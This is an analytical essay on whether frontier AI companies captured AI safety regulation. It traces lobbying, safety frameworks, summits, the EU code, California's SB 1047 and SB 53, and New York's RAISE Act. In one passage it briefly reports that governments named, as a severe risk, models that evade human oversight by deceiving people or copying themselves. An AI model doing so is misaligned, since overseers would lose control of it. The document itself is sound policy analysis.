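OpenAI lobbied to weaken the European Union's AI Act, which counts against the claim that leading companies want strict rules to keep out rivals. TIME published documents showing this in June 2023, while Altman was touring the world calling for regulation. In a paper sent to European officials in September 2022, OpenAI had argued that GPT-3, then its main language model, was not itself a high-risk system, although people could put it to high-risk uses. Transformer also contrasts the company's public support for regulation with its efforts to weaken the Act.

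The dates make this look a little less like hypocrisy. OpenAI wrote its paper before it released ChatGPT and eight months before Altman asked the Senate for licences, so its views might have changed. A company could also sincerely make both requests. The European draft threatened to impose duties on a model that OpenAI was already selling, while the licences would have applied to more dangerous models, most of which nobody had built yet. Both requests would still have served OpenAI's interests.

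TIME's finding that OpenAI sought lighter rules is strong evidence against the idea that it wanted strict rules as such, since a business trying to burden its rivals would not usually ask a government to lighten the burden. The finding is still consistent with a more modest theory, that a company supports rules it helps to design, that apply mainly in the future and that it expects to satisfy easily. Regulatory capture can mean weak rules as well as rules that shut out competitors. Ng and LeCun were mostly warning about rules that shut out competitors, while TIME's documents were evidence of capture through weak rules.

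The danger of weak rules mattered more to the people deciding whether to speak. They had reason to worry even if companies were not exaggerating the threat of extinction, because a company could describe that threat gravely in public and argue in private that its current product fell outside the law. Stuart Russell, who had signed the pause letter, said in September 2023 that the technology sector had hampered regulation for so long that officials were "running around like headless chickens" (Taylor, 2023, *Spies, scientists, defense officials, and tech founders can't agree*).

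Other companies also met with lawmakers. Transformer cites the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, which found that two-thirds of the meetings members of the European Parliament held about AI in 2023 were with companies and trade associations. The count does not show who persuaded whom, and companies have good reason to attend meetings about a law that will regulate them. But OpenAI's argument about GPT-3 was reasonable, and a busy official might well have accepted it. To challenge it, the official would have needed help from someone who understood the model and did not work for the company selling it.

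## 2023 to 2026: how company documents entered official definitions of risk

By late 2023, both companies and independent people were advising governments on frontier AI. Over the next three years, governments came to rely on safety frameworks, documents in which a developer says which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. In 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish one. A European code asked for them in 2025, and California and New York then passed laws requiring them. Governments chose some parts of the resulting definitions of risk but let companies decide how dangerous a model must be before anyone has to act.

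### The Senate's closed forums

Chuck Schumer thought ordinary committee hearings were not enough for AI, so in June 2023 he announced a series of private "AI Insight Forums". *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker* (Miller, 2023) lists who attended. On 13 September, 22 guests met more than 65 senators, who could not ask questions. *Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer to hold secret meeting with AI leaders* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2023), published before the meeting, named 15 of the guests. Ten were current or former technology executives, including Altman, Musk and Zuckerberg. The other five included the president of the AFL-CIO, an American trade union federation, and Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who attended, said closed sessions for technology giants set a "terrible precedent" for writing laws.

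Schumer asked whether the government should regulate AI, and every guest raised a hand. Some wanted a new agency to do it, while others preferred existing bodies such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

The eighth forum, on 6 December, was about "doomsday scenarios". Its 17 guests included Jared Kaplan of Anthropic and Aleksander Mądry of OpenAI, but also Bengio, Russell and Malo Bourgon, who ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that had long warned of extinction. Schumer first gave each guest 30 seconds to estimate the probability that AGI would end in doom. Russell told Miller that the people who answered zero were almost exactly those with a financial interest. That is one guest's impression, but it counts against the theory that the industry as a whole was spreading fear. Other guests said participants quickly rejected the idea that companies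 were raising the alarm to shut out competitors.

People independent of the companies were therefore able to speak to senators about extinction in the same room as the companies, but few senators heard them. Besides the eighth forum's four hosts, Miller lists only two senators who attended any of it, while the famous executives had earlier drawn about two-thirds of the Senate.

### Bletchley and the homework statement

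Britain held its AI safety summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The government had asked leading developers to publish their safety policies beforehand. At the summit, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration that expressed particular concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology but set no threshold or test. The only guidance on when a model would be too dangerous to release was in the companies' documents.

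Twelve of the civil-society organisations and individuals at the summit objected to this dependence in a joint statement, AI Now Institute's *As leaders look to international dialogues*. They wrote that companies "cannot be allowed to assign and mark their own homework". They wanted laws requiring independent testing, and research free of industry influence. They also warned that treating a narrow section of the industry as the main experts on AI risk would concentrate its power further.

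The signatories, most of whom worked on present harms, asked governments to address those harms first. But the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank concerned with extreme risks, signed alongside the Algorithmic Justice League. The pause letter's signatories had made a similar demand.

The statement's signatories also asked that evaluators get access to models "on terms that are established by regulators and researchers". This is stricter than asking only for outside testers, because testers who depend on the company for access can examine only what it provides.

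### What the government institutes can test

Britain and the United States each announced a government AI safety institute around the time of the summit. In 2025 the British one became the AI Security Institute, and the American one, part of the Commerce Department, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Their staff test models themselves, so a minister no longer has to rely entirely on a developer's account. In August 2024, the American institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to receive major new models before and after their public release. The agreements were voluntary and did not let the institute stop a release.

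Voluntary access can limit what testers find. Suppose a laboratory trial with novices takes eight weeks and a company offers its model ten days before release. The testers would have to use a quicker test, such as written questions, which cannot show whether a novice could follow the model's instructions. They might also need a version of the model without the safeguards that make it refuse dangerous requests, or they might measure only the refusals. When access is voluntary, the company decides whether to supply that version and how long the testers may keep it.

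The institutes do get information that the public does not. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) reports that Anthropic keeps a list of the specific weapons-related capabilities that would make it adopt stronger protections. Anthropic shares the list only with selected organisations, such as the AI Safety Institute and the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own safety body. It has good reason to keep the list secret, because publishing it could draw attackers' attention to the most useful steps towards a biological weapon. But without the list, legislators and independent scientists cannot judge whether Anthropic has set the right threshold for stronger protections.

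### A biological-weapons threshold in company frameworks

Anthropic published its first framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, promising stronger protections for any model that substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines or textbooks. A later version described the threshold for weapons more precisely, as the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, but left open how much help is significant. The Future of Life Institute quotes Anthropic as saying it was "uncertain how to choose a specific threshold", which is why it kept the list.

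OpenAI's framework used two levels. A "High" capability increases existing routes to severe harm, and a "Critical" one creates new kinds of routes. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) found that these two frameworks and Google DeepMind's all covered biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that could copy themselves or automate AI research. All three also promised to test whether a model was approaching a dangerous threshold.

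The companies had outside help in designing this kind of document, which governments later adopted. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, promoted such policies in 2023 under its earlier name, ARC Evals, and Anthropic thanked it for help with the first one. Each company still set its own threshold and could change it.

### From Seoul to Paris

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and China's Zhipu, had agreed to publish frameworks of this kind. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (AGORA, 2024) commits each company to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable, explain how it chose them, and say what it will do if a model reaches one. In the extreme, a company promises not to develop or deploy a model at all if it cannot keep the risk below the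 threshold.

The companies were to set their thresholds with input from "trusted actors", including their home governments "as appropriate". The same phrase qualifies their promises to consider outside evaluations, to assess risks before and during training, and to give governments details they cannot publish. These promises leave open the question that Belfield (2025) takes up in *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* The companies could also withhold information from the public if publishing it would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the benefit. Each company would judge this for itself, at least at first. It also had to explain how, "if at all", outsiders took part in assessing its models.

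The next day, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, 27 countries and the European Union agreed that a model could pose a severe risk if it could "meaningfully assist" non-state actors in making, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons. They said the same of a model that could evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself. The governments chose much the same threats as the companies, and their term "meaningfully" is no easier to measure than Anthropic's "significantly".

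They did plan to go further. Michelle Donelan, Britain's technology secretary, said that companies would set the thresholds beyond which they would not release models, and that countries would together set thresholds for when risks become severe. The countries hoped to develop proposals with companies, civil society and academics in time for the next summit, in France. Shared thresholds would have given officials something to compare each framework with.

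The Paris summit of February 2025 did not produce them. It was called an "action" summit instead of a safety summit, and US Vice President JD Vance said there, "I'm not here to talk about AI safety." Whittlestone, in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, uses the episode to illustrate how quickly political interest in the subject can fade. That May, the industry published its own paper on the question, Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), which describes company frameworks as "an essential tool" for managing severe risks. Governments had largely stopped doing this work, so the companies did not need to push them out of it.

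### The European code

The European Union went further than the Seoul commitments. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if the developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it. A code of practice published in July 2025 sets out how developers of such models can comply. It lists four risks they must always assess: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. A developer that signs the code's safety chapter has to write a framework, define levels of risk, and explain when it would consider a risk acceptable.

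The developer therefore still decides how much help with a pathogen is too much, but outsiders can check more of its work. It must send its framework to the European Commission's AI Office and bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already known to be safe or the developer cannot find anyone qualified. The Act also allows the Commission to evaluate models itself and impose fines. These provisions come closer than the Seoul commitments to what the civil-society statement demanded, although the exceptions could weaken them considerably if few evaluators are qualified.

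Independent experts led the drafting of the code, and Bengio chaired one of the working groups. Companies also took part, and critics thought the companies had gained too much. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, say that successive drafts diluted the code until protections for human rights were optional. They cite a 2025 commentary for this and do not trace the change to particular requests from companies. If they are right, the code became weaker on present harms while its provisions on catastrophic risks remained fairly detailed. An independent adviser who worked on discrimination would have minded that, but one who cared mainly about extinction might not have.

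### California and New York

California adopted a similar law, SB 53, after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a more demanding bill on catastrophic harm, in 2024 and asked a group of experts for advice. SB 53 was meant to carry out their report, which appeared in June 2025. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called the bill much narrower than SB 1047 and "very light-touch", because it relied on transparency to keep developers safe and accountable. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025.

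Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists the law's four main duties for developers. They must publish a framework, post a report before they make a new frontier model available, send the state their assessments of catastrophic risk, and report critical safety incidents. The law also protects whistleblowers, so an employee who thinks her company is ignoring its own framework can tell the state. This matters because an outsider would seldom find out.

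The legislature chose the threats and the scope. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, through a single incident, such as a model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and reserves its strictest duties for developers with more than $500 million in revenue. Those duties extend to risks from models that a company uses only internally. The compute threshold may not stay useful for long. Anthropic's Kaplan wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most Claude models released that year had taken fewer operations than this to train.

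The California Legislature's bill *Artificial intelligence models* leaves large developers to decide how much help with a weapon is too much. Each must "write, implement, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework that explains, among other things, what thresholds the developer uses to identify dangerous capabilities and how it draws on national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". The law doesn't specify a source for these practices, but the Frontier Model Forum's papers are an obvious place to look. A company could therefore cite practices it had helped to write as evidence that its framework was sound.

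New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in 2025. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, she complained that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Andrews's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* reports that, after pressure from the technology industry, she and the legislature then agreed to replace much of the text with California's. Her complaint was reasonable, since a company needs to know what a law requires, but California's text leaves many of the specifics to the company itself.

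Hochul signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models* says large developers must "implement, publish, and adhere to" their frameworks. The amendment cut the maximum penalties by 90 percent, leaving $1 million for a company's first violation and $3 million for any later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

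According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), New York will also have a new office in its Department of Financial Services that can make rules. California has no equivalent. The office might eventually ask for more than the companies already do if it hires people who understand the tests. Otherwise, its officials will have to ask the companies what is feasible.

### Which parts the companies decide

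| Part of the definition | Seoul commitments | European code | California and New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | Company decides, though governments named weapons and evading oversight the next day | Code names four risks | Law names the catastrophic risks |
| Threshold for being covered | Most capable general-purpose models | Normally 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁶ operations, with most duties above $500 million in revenue |
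| Test, and the result that counts as dangerous | Company decides | Company decides and explains to the AI Office | Company decides and publishes |
| Tester | Company, with outsiders "as appropriate" | Company and outside evaluators, with exceptions | Company, which must describe how it uses outsiders |
| Consequence | Company decides | Company's framework, backed by fines | Company's framework, backed by penalties |

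The third row matters most for biological weapons. Suppose two developers, Dray and Elm, each build a model and run the same trial, with the same results: 10 of 200 novices complete a set of laboratory tasks without the model, and 30 of 200 do with it. A doubling of the success rate counts as dangerous under Dray's framework, so Dray must hold its model back. Elm's framework sets the threshold at a success rate of 20 percent. Because its novices reached only 15 percent, Elm can release an equally dangerous model, and both companies will have obeyed the law.

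Dray could also rewrite its framework. In California, a company that makes a material change must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, but it does not need the state's approval. Dray might have a good reason, such as evidence that the laboratory tasks were too easy, or it might simply want to compete with Elm. An official would need to know a good deal about laboratory work to tell the difference.

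Still, making a company follow its own framework is a real change. A developer that broke its Seoul promise risked only embarrassment, while one that breaks its framework in California can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. That is at most 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company just above the $500 million revenue threshold, and 0.01 percent for one with $10 billion. Because the penalty applies to broken promises, precise promises carry more legal risk than vague ones, and lawyers may well advise a developer to promise less.

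Publication could have the opposite effect. Once Dray and Elm have both published their frameworks, a journalist or a rival can ask Elm why its threshold is higher, and a legislature can make the stricter threshold the minimum for every company. This works only if the published documents include the thresholds. Anthropic's confidential list suggests that they may not for biological weapons, for a reason most safety advocates would accept.

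Leaving the line to companies doesn't by itself prove capture. No government had a better number, and Anthropic admitted it was unsure how to choose one. A legislature that wrote a bad number into law might be unable to change it for years. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) records the California legislature's finding that safety "will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care", which acknowledges some of this dependence on companies. The evidence for capture would be stronger if independent scientists had offered a usable threshold and companies had persuaded officials to drop it. Without such a case, information asymmetry is the more likely explanation, and it would have led to much the same law even without company lobbying.

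### What policy experts feared

Two studies have looked for industry influence more systematically. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with a current and a former congressional staffer, academics, and people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. They did not approach anyone then working for a company developing general-purpose AI. They asked interviewees which outcomes the industry wanted would harm the public, showed each of them a table of ways companies might influence policy, and asked which mattered most in AI.

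Most interviewees feared that companies would get weak rules or none. Only three discussed the use of AI policy to affect competition, which Ng and LeCun had warned about. One of these thought regulatory barriers were irrelevant when a training run could cost a billion dollars. Another interviewee, who had worked in Congress, suggested that a large company might want its existing practices written into law, so that it would have nothing new to pay for and its competitors would have to catch up. This could explain why a company would support SB 53, though the interview took place more than a year before the law passed.

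| Channel of influence | Interviews, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 |
| Lobbying and other advocacy | 13 |
| Influence over academics | 10 |
| Controlling information | 9 |
| Officials' regard for technical or social status | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

Interviewees described safety frameworks as one way companies set the agenda. One said that announcements such as Anthropic's policy and the voluntary commitments companies made to the White House in 2023 "essentially" set the agenda for regulation. Another described workshops where companies framed the question of which harms were most important. The former staffer said companies liked to argue about technical details, where legislators are at a disadvantage, like someone disputing strategy with the military using the military's own statistics. Wei and colleagues add that self-regulation can be beneficial and that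 companies may be sincere about it.

The same former staffer gave an example of how hard it is to separate help from influence. A cryptocurrency exchange sent former government officials to a congressional hearing, where they mixed useful, expert information with points that served the company. Legislators could learn from them, but those who listened uncritically would have absorbed the company's view along with the facts.

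Wei and colleagues define capture as occurring only when industry has influenced a policy and the policy harms the public as a result. Most of their interviewees did not think American AI policy had been captured, though many worried about the industry's influence. The interviewees also disagreed about what the public interest was, naming 14 different goals for regulation, from preventing harm to legal certainty.

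The sample was small and not random, and showing interviewees a list of channels may have prompted them to mention those channels. The study also included no company employees, who knew most about what their companies privately wanted. It is better evidence of what informed outsiders worried about than of how often companies got what they wanted. One interviewee noted that Schumer's former top aide had become a policy executive at Microsoft, which was then the only company with two representatives at the first Insight Forum. That may show unusual access, but nobody has shown that it changed the text of a bill.

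### What 100 news articles show

Birhane and colleagues used news reports instead of interviews. They drew up a list of 27 mechanisms of capture, including lobbying, private meetings, hiring former officials, and industry groups that set standards without other interested parties. They then looked for examples in 100 articles. They picked 25 at random from a collection they had compiled, and the other 75 were Reuters articles published around the time of the British, South Korean and French summits and the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act. They found 249 instances in all, but none in 11 of the Reuters articles.

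The researchers also recorded the arguments that people in the articles used to justify capture. The most common were that regulation stifles innovation, in 16 articles, and that it is red tape, in 15. Others appealed to the national interest or to competitiveness. None of the 11 types of argument they identified was a warning of extinction, although two of the three summits had been largely about severe risks. If companies were using fear of extinction to get the rules they wanted, one might expect it to appear in this list. The result fits better with what the experts told Wei and colleagues, that the main danger was weak regulation. However, the researchers were looking for arguments that helped companies avoid oversight, so they might have missed a warning that a company used to win a licence requirement.

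There are reasons to be cautious about the figure of 249. Two people read each article separately. They chose the same mechanisms for 21 of the 100 articles, had at least one in common for another 44, and had none in common for 35. They then discussed their differences and dropped any mechanisms they could not agree on. The results also varied with the source of the articles. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the articles from the researchers' own collection but only 3 percent of those from Reuters. The list of mechanisms is also very broad. Many of the instances involve ignoring or misinterpreting existing laws, such as those on copyright and privacy, which a company can do without influencing a new rule.

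Birhane and colleagues call capture an emergency, but they say their study does not measure how much of it occurs or how the mechanisms affected regulation. Wei and colleagues did not measure these things either. Both collected their evidence too early to test the laws that rely most on company frameworks. The interviews ended in February 2024 and the news articles in March 2025, before the final European code, SB 53 and the RAISE Act. To find out how often companies changed rules, someone would have to compare successive drafts with what each company asked for, then check whether officials had other reasons for the changes.

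## 2024 to 2026: what companies did when binding rules were proposed

In 2023, both sides of the debate about regulatory capture were mostly guessing at what AI companies wanted. From 2024, American legislators wrote bills on catastrophic risk, and companies had to say in writing which clauses they could accept. If rules based on extinction risk served the leading companies, one would expect those companies to have backed them.

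### What each theory predicts

| | If companies want barriers to rivals | If companies want weak rules | If companies sincerely fear catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| A strict bill | Support it | Oppose it or ask for fewer duties | Support it, or ask for changes that keep its safety effect |
| An exemption for small developers | Oppose it | Not care much | Accept it if small developers are unlikely to build dangerous models |
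| A law requiring what they already do | Support it if rivals do less | Accept it, especially instead of something stricter | Support it as a start |
| Federal pre-emption of state laws | Support it if the federal law is strict | Support it even if no federal law follows | Oppose it unless a good federal law follows |

Whether a company supports or opposes a bill is fairly weak evidence of whether it fears catastrophe. A company that does might still oppose a badly written bill, and one that doesn't might support a mild law to prevent a harsher one. The changes a company asks for are more informative because they show which duties it wanted to avoid.

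### What SB 1047 required

The first serious test was SB 1047, introduced by Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco. *Senate Bill No. 1047* (California Legislature, 2024) covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer had to secure it against theft, be able to shut it down completely, and write a safety protocol. The developer could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure. From 2026, an outside auditor would check each developer's compliance every year.

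Under the bill, developers would not need a licence and would judge for themselves whether a risk was unreasonable, but the state attorney general could sue if they judged badly. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, a first penalty could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and later penalties 30 percent. For a model that used $100 million of computing, those limits would be $10 million and $30 million.

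SB 1047 was therefore milder in one important way than the licensing Altman had asked the Senate for in May 2023. Wiener said it would write into law what the largest companies had already promised voluntarily.

*Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, from Scott Wiener's office, lists three sponsors of the bill: the political arm of the Center for AI Safety; Encode Justice, a youth-led group that campaigns on AI; and Economic Security California Action, whose director wanted to curb the "unchecked power" of big technology companies. Hinton and Bengio also supported the bill. The Assembly passed it by 49 votes to 15 on 28 August 2024, and the Senate gave its final approval the next day. In Yandle's terms, the safety advocates were the Baptists, and the AI companies, as the bootleggers, should have welcomed the bill.

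### Most of the large companies opposed it

Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reports that Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk, who owned the AI company xAI, cautiously supported it. Local News Matters quotes Google's warning that California would become "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI. Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI* reports Meta's complaint that the bill required compliance with standards that did not exist and put unrealistic obligations on open models.

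OpenAI's opposition is the most telling, because its chief executive had asked for regulation so prominently. OpenAI (2024) argued that frontier models raise national security questions that federal agencies have the expertise to handle and states do not. Wiener replied that the company "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill" (Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024)). He was nearly right, since Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, had objected to California enforcing rules on weapons risks at all, without saying what a better rule would be.

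Kwon pointed to federal bills OpenAI supported instead. He said they would back the government's AI safety institute, give researchers access to computing and improve AI education. None of those purposes required OpenAI to do anything. *SB 1047 final takes and also AB 3211* proposed testing the company's reason by asking whether it would support the same bill as a federal law. The essay also asked people who had said SB 1047 would give OpenAI a permanent monopoly whether they wanted to withdraw the claim.

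Opponents of SB 1047 told Fortune (2024) that the bill could concentrate power over AI in a few rich companies. Andrew Ng, who had accused those companies of inventing the fear of extinction, also opposed it. But the companies that would supposedly have gained this power did not want the bill. This is strong evidence against the claim about SB 1047 but weaker evidence against the general theory, since OpenAI might still have welcomed a federal licence that it expected to get easily.

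The bill's critics also included organisations with little to gain from weak rules for OpenAI. Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face (2024), which all work with open software or models, supported the goal of responsible development but feared that the bill as written in early August would harm the open-source community. A developer can release a model openly and still meet a requirement to be able to shut down the copies it controls, but it also has to consider what others might do with the copies it does not control.

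Kwon did suggest that states could write rules on bias in hiring and on deepfakes, and help to build data centres and power plants. OpenAI was steering a legislature that wanted to regulate catastrophic harms towards present ones, although critics had accused the companies of using extinction to distract governments from present harms.

### What Anthropic asked California to change

In July 2024, Anthropic told the Assembly that it would support the bill only if legislators made a long list of changes (Anthropic, 2024). It wanted the state to require developers to publish a safety plan but let them decide what was in it. Under its proposal, the state could sue before any harm occurred only if a developer had no plan, failed to carry out its plan, or made false statements, or if a catastrophe was imminent. If a catastrophe happened, a poor plan would make the developer more likely to be liable.

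The company had a serious argument for this. Its executives had spent months writing the Responsible Scaling Policy and still found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product. A state agency that had never built a frontier model might well require the wrong tests and lock everyone into them. But the argument also makes officials' lack of knowledge a reason to let companies decide what the plan contains, which can lead to capture through information.

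In August, Anthropic (2024) wrote to Governor Newsom that the amended SB 1047 was about halfway between the original bill and Anthropic's own version. It said the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but that it was not certain of this. The table shows what happened to some of Anthropic's July requests in SB 1047 and SB 53, the law California passed in 2025.

| Anthropic's request in July 2024 | SB 1047 as passed in 2024 | SB 53 as passed in 2025 |
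|---|---|---|
| Abolish a planned state division for frontier models | Abolished, but a new board and an existing agency took on some of its powers | No such body; a state department advises the legislature |
| Allow 15 days to report an incident instead of 72 hours | Not adopted | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Leave contractors out of the whistleblower rules | Not adopted | Contractors left out |
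| Drop identity checks on large customers of computing centres | Not adopted | No such checks |
| Count the quality of a company's plan when deciding liability for a catastrophe | Adopted | No such clause |

By 2025, Anthropic had most of the lighter duties it had asked for, but SB 53 left out the liability that was supposed to make those duties safe and that Anthropic had called the core of its proposal. Anthropic had warned Newsom that with transparency alone, companies could "declare very weak safety and security practices" and face little more than public disapproval. SB 53 goes further than disapproval by fining companies that break their own plans, but a company can easily follow a very weak plan.

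This doesn't prove that Anthropic caused the changes, since trade associations also wanted many of them and any legislator might have conceded some. But the letters show that the company most often accused of using fear to obtain strict rules asked in detail for a less strict one and publicly explained why.

### The veto

Newsom (2024) vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He objected mainly that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which might give the public "a false sense of security" when smaller, specialised ones could be just as dangerous. He also thought it ignored whether people were using a model for risky tasks, such as making critical decisions or handling sensitive data.

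These objections are reasonable, but they do not explain very well why he signed SB 53 a year later. SB 53 has the same compute threshold and applies its main duties only to large companies, so a small developer with a dangerous model is more likely to escape it than SB 1047. The two bills differed much more in how much they demanded of companies, so that burden was probably a larger part of his reason for the veto than his message suggests. He opened the message by noting that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California.

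Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, and other members of California's congressional delegation had joined companies in asking Newsom to reject the bill if it passed. Newsom also pointed out that he had signed more than a dozen bills on "specific, known risks" from AI in the previous 30 days. For catastrophic risks, he set up a working group instead of signing a law.

### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

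The working group's report led to SB 53, and the companies' positions were milder this time. Anthropic is the only frontier developer on the committee's list of supporters before the final vote. The listed opponents are mostly trade associations, and OpenAI, Google and Meta do not appear on either side under their own names. Their absence isn't good evidence that they were neutral, because a company that doesn't want to oppose a safety bill publicly can let a trade association do it.

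OpenAI's *Letter to Governor Newsom on harmonized regulation*, sent in August 2025, asked California to treat a developer as compliant with state rules if it had a safety agreement with a federal agency or had signed a parallel framework such as the European code. OpenAI already had a federal agreement and had signed the code. *The Safe Harbor Trap*, by nomadsvagabonds, called the request a strategic attempt to weaken the bill. There is a good case for not making a company prove the same thing to several governments, but a voluntary federal agreement is not equivalent to a state law with penalties. The final law lets the state accept federal rules in place of its own only if they are at least as strict.

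SB 53's successive drafts also provide a kind of evidence that earlier studies of capture lacked. The committee lists changes that legislators made "to address opposition concerns". They removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and let companies keep their assessments of internally used models from the public. The audit requirement was in line with the advice of Newsom's own experts, who had emphasised independent evaluation. This is the clearest example in the record of legislators setting aside independent advice after objections that included the industry's, although the committee does not say which opponent asked for which change.

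Another of these changes raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. Anthropic praised the exemption for smaller companies, which a company that wanted barriers to rivals should have resisted. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations objected to it, arguing that small developers such as China's DeepSeek can also build dangerous models. Their members would have been among the companies still covered by the rules, so the groups may have wanted their members' rivals to be covered too. Their argument was still reasonable, and Newsom's experts had made it earlier.

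The original version of New York's RAISE Act was stricter and was received less favorably. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in June 2025 that it was too broad and might hurt small companies. Alex Bores, the assemblyman who co-wrote it, replied that it did not apply to small companies. After Governor Hochul negotiated changes that brought the act close to California's law, both Anthropic and OpenAI spoke well of it. As with SB 1047, their support increased when the requirements were reduced.

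### Attempts to override the states

Companies that had lost an argument in one state could still ask Congress to overrule that state. In March 2025 OpenAI proposed that the federal government protect developers from state AI laws in return for voluntary cooperation with a federal agency. In May the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The bill contained no federal safety rules to replace those laws. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, opposed the freeze in The New York Times as too blunt and asked for a national transparency standard instead. The Senate removed the freeze from the bill on 1 July by 99 votes to 1, and a later attempt to override state AI laws through the annual defence bill also failed.

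President Trump then signed an executive order in December 2025. A president cannot repeal a state law, so the order told the Justice Department to sue states over their AI laws and threatened to withhold some of their federal broadband money. Schneier on Security's *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* describes the order as a challenge to voters in both Republican and Democratic states. In March 2026 the White House published a national framework. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Coming AI Backlash* says it also focused on pre-empting state rules.

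The ten-year freeze on state rules is a particularly clear test of why people opposed SB 1047. Anyone who opposed it only because frontier rules should be federal had good reason to insist on federal rules before giving up the state ones. A freeze without federal rules suited only those who wanted few rules or none, or who thought bad state laws were worse than a gap in regulation.

### The charge from the White House

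The order owed much to David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's adviser on AI. Leicht, in *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics*, describes it as a commitment Sacks had made that his allies then had to fulfil. Two months before the order, Sacks had also made the capture charge, this time from inside the government.

On 13 October 2025 Clark published *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*. He wrote that the shapes that frightened him in his dark bedroom as a child turned out to be harmless objects when he switched on the light, but that AI systems were real creatures that people did not fully understand. He described himself as optimistic about the technology but deeply afraid of it, and wanted the public to press companies for more information. Sacks replied the next day that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering"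 and was principally responsible for a frenzy of state regulation that was hurting start-ups.

Amodei answered a week later. He wrote that harming start-ups would make no sense because they were among Anthropic's most important customers. The company had supported SB 53's exemption for firms with less than $500 million in revenue, and it would have preferred a national standard to a set of state standards.

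The record supports Amodei on start-ups. The main duties in SB 53 do not apply to them, and Anthropic had spent the summer of 2024 asking for less regulation of all companies, including itself. One company also could not plausibly be responsible for the more than 1,200 AI bills that state legislators introduced in 2025, most of which did not concern frontier models.

Sacks could have made a stronger version of the charge. Anthropic told the Assembly that SB 53 would "formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow". It added that without such a law, competition might push companies to cut back on safety and disclosure. A company that already pays for safety tests gains if the law makes its rivals pay too, but a company that sincerely wanted everyone to test their models would ask for the same law. Anthropic's support for SB 53 therefore does not show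 which motive it had. Support for a law that cost Anthropic more than its existing practices would be better evidence of sincerity. SB 1047, with its annual audits and liability, would probably have cost it more, but Anthropic's support for that bill was hesitant.

### "Capture" as an argument against any rule

By then, some safety advocates had begun to complain of "reverse regulatory capture", in which an industry opposes a rule by calling it capture. The accusation is useful to the industry because it appeals to people who distrust large companies. A voter who would ignore a venture capitalist's complaint about red tape might listen if the venture capitalist said OpenAI had schemed to get the rule for its own benefit.

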